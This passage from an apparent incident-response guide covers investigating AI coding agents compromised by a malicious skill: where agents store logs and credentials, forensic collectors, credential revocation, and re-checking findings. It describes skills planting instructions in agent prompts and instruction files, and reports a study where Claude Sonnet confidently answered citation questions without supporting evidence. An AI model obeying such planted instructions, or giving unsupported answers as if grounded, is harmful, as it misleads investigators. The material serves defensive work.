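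The team shouldn't restart the agent to see what it was doing. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, found that OpenClaw deletes logs more than 24 hours old early in its start-up, so a restart could destroy the record of the night before. Session transcripts last longer, and OpenClaw only renames the file when a user deletes one. Claude Code and Codex may behave differently, but copying the disk first is safe in every case.

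Kramer lists where the two agents keep their main files in the user's home folder:

| Record | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Login tokens | .claude/.credentials.json | .codex/auth.json |
| Settings | .claude/settings.json and .claude.json | .codex/config.toml and .codex/rules/ |
| Sessions | .claude/projects/ and .claude/sessions/ | .codex/sessions/ and .codex/archived_sessions/ |
| Prompt history | .claude/history.jsonl | .codex/history.jsonl |

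Intrinsec notes that Codex's prompt history contains only the user's messages, so investigators need the session files to see what the agent did. A full disk copy also captures project folders, which can hold their own settings and instructions.

An attacker may already have altered these records. *Lab Notes* (2026) points out that Claude Code's session logs have no protection against tampering, so anyone who controls the workstation can edit or delete them. A team that has been sending copies of the logs to another computer can compare the two versions. Gruber and Hilgert suggest a similar check for OpenClaw, in which a tool call that appears in the program's log but not in the transcript may be a sign of tampering.

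### Tools for collecting an agent's records

*AgentDFIR* is an open-source tool for this job. Its documentation lists 12 agents whose records it can read, including Claude Code and Codex. It copies the files, hashes them as it copies, logs anything it couldn't read and never runs a suspect program. It can also list the tool servers on a machine and try to trace each line of an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, to the session that wrote it. The trace could show whether a malicious skill left instructions behind.

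The documentation describes no independent test of these functions. AgentDFIR can generate artificial incidents for practice, but the same project wrote both the incidents and the detection rules, so a good result on those incidents would be weak evidence that the functions work.

Blacklight finds files from Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity, and comes with search rules for defenders. Kramer tried it on a Windows desktop and a MacBook at home, and acknowledges that its own search for secrets in transcripts may produce many false alarms. Gruber and Hilgert based their prototype on a more careful experiment, comparing disk images from before and after each action, but they used a single Linux system and the prototype covers only OpenClaw.

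Other options include a timeline program that reads Claude Code and Codex records (IRFlow's *AI Artifacts*) and a commercial collector that gathers prompts, tool calls and approvals (Binalyze's *AI Agent Events*). The collector stores only a shortened, redacted excerpt of each prompt, so the team has to save the original transcript as well.

AgentDFIR and Binalyze link their records with hashes, so a later change to the collected copy should be detectable. The hashes don't show whether someone changed the transcript before collection. A team can test a collector by running an agent on a practice machine, deleting one tool call from the transcript, and checking whether the collector's report shows the gap.

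A collector also has access to everything the agent recorded, so it belongs in the kit before an incident. One of AgentDFIR's installation commands downloads a script from GitHub and runs it immediately. A responder who used that command on a compromised workstation would add unreviewed code to the evidence.

### Removing every copy and every credential

When a registry removes a malicious skill, installed copies remain, so the team has to find them itself. It can start with the inventory, but that lists only recorded installations. A colleague may have copied the skill into a project folder, and the private mirror, the offline kit or a stored machine image may also contain it. The team has to block the skill in the mirror before deleting any copies, or a workstation could install it again.

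A search by file hash misses a copy with even one changed character, so the team should also search for the external address in the script and for unusual phrases from SKILL.md.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Claude Code left evidence in all six places the detector examined, including its program files, settings and network connections, while a short home-made agent left only a network connection and a shell. A search for known installation folders would miss such an agent and any skill it used.

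Rebuilding an affected workstation is safer than deleting the skill, because a hook or a changed software source can remain after the deletion. According to SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images because responders couldn't distinguish leftover test code from real rootkits. The team should check that its own image was made before the malicious component arrived.

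Revocation should cover every secret the component could have reached. The logs may show only some of what it read. If the memory-forensics skill proves malicious, the list would include:

| Secret | Where the skill's script could find it | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| EDR console login | The endpoint server's settings | Cancels it first and looks for actions nobody requested |
| SIEM login | The log-search server's settings | Cancels it and looks for searches from unfamiliar addresses |
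| The agent's own login | The agent's login file | Ends every session from the provider's side |
| SSH keys and cloud logins | The responder's home folder | Removes the SSH keys from all servers and cancels the cloud logins |
| Signing keys | The memory dump | Replaces them and checks everything signed since the skill ran |

Waiting for the agent's login to expire isn't safe. Kramer explains that the login file may also contain a refresh token, which can provide access after the first token expires. Logging out on the workstation could delete evidence, so the team should end the sessions from the provider's website on another machine.

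The team should try each revoked credential to confirm that it fails, so that it doesn't repeat Cline's mistake of deleting the wrong token. It should also revoke all the old credentials before issuing any replacements, which Trivy failed to do.

### Which findings still count

The team checks the evidence first. If the memory dump still matches a hash that someone stored on another computer before the skill ran, the team can analyse it again. If the only recorded hash was on the compromised workstation, the team needs another copy from the source, which may be impossible to get for memory.

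The team then reviews the findings. *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics, distinguishes evidence that an agent had a tool from evidence that it used the tool. Evidence that the agent had the tool is enough to justify cancelling a credential, but the team needs evidence of use to review a finding, because it has to know what passed through the malicious component.

- A finding that a person reached with other tools on another machine can stand.
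- A finding that came from the skill's output has to be redone from the original evidence.
- Search results from another tool in the same session may be sound if the SIEM has its own record of them. The agent's interpretation of those results isn't, because the skill's instructions were in the same prompt.
- A finding that a machine is clean needs checking early. Nobody is likely to look at that machine again, and the intruder may still be on it.

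Running the agent again on the same case doesn't show what happened the first time. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident records of agent runs, distinguishes rerunning an agent from reconstructing the original run using sealed records. Even good records may be incomplete. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw doesn't store the full prompt the model received, so investigators can't always tell what influenced the model.

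The team should be careful if it asks a second model which findings in the transcript are sound. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 64 records of agents doing tasks for a simulated bank, and asked two models to identify the sources each agent had cited. In one version, they withheld the table that linked the agent's citation labels to those sources. In 28 cases nobody could answer properly without the table, but Claude Sonnet gave a definite answer in 26 of them and was right in 22.

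Those 22 correct guesses would be especially troublesome in an investigation, because a reviewer who checked only the answers would conclude that the model had evidence for them. Both models did better with the table. An ordinary program given the same records also handled these questions correctly. A team should therefore keep the links between findings and tool outputs, and have a program or a person check them.

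Finally, the team has to revisit the actions it took based on the findings. In the build-server case, the skill's output pointed to a suspicious account, and the agent then asked to isolate two more machines. A colleague should repeat the account search in the SIEM's own console and examine both machines with a clean copy of the kit before anyone reconnects them. If the intruder did not use that account, the team has to restore its owner's access and search again for the account the intruder did use.
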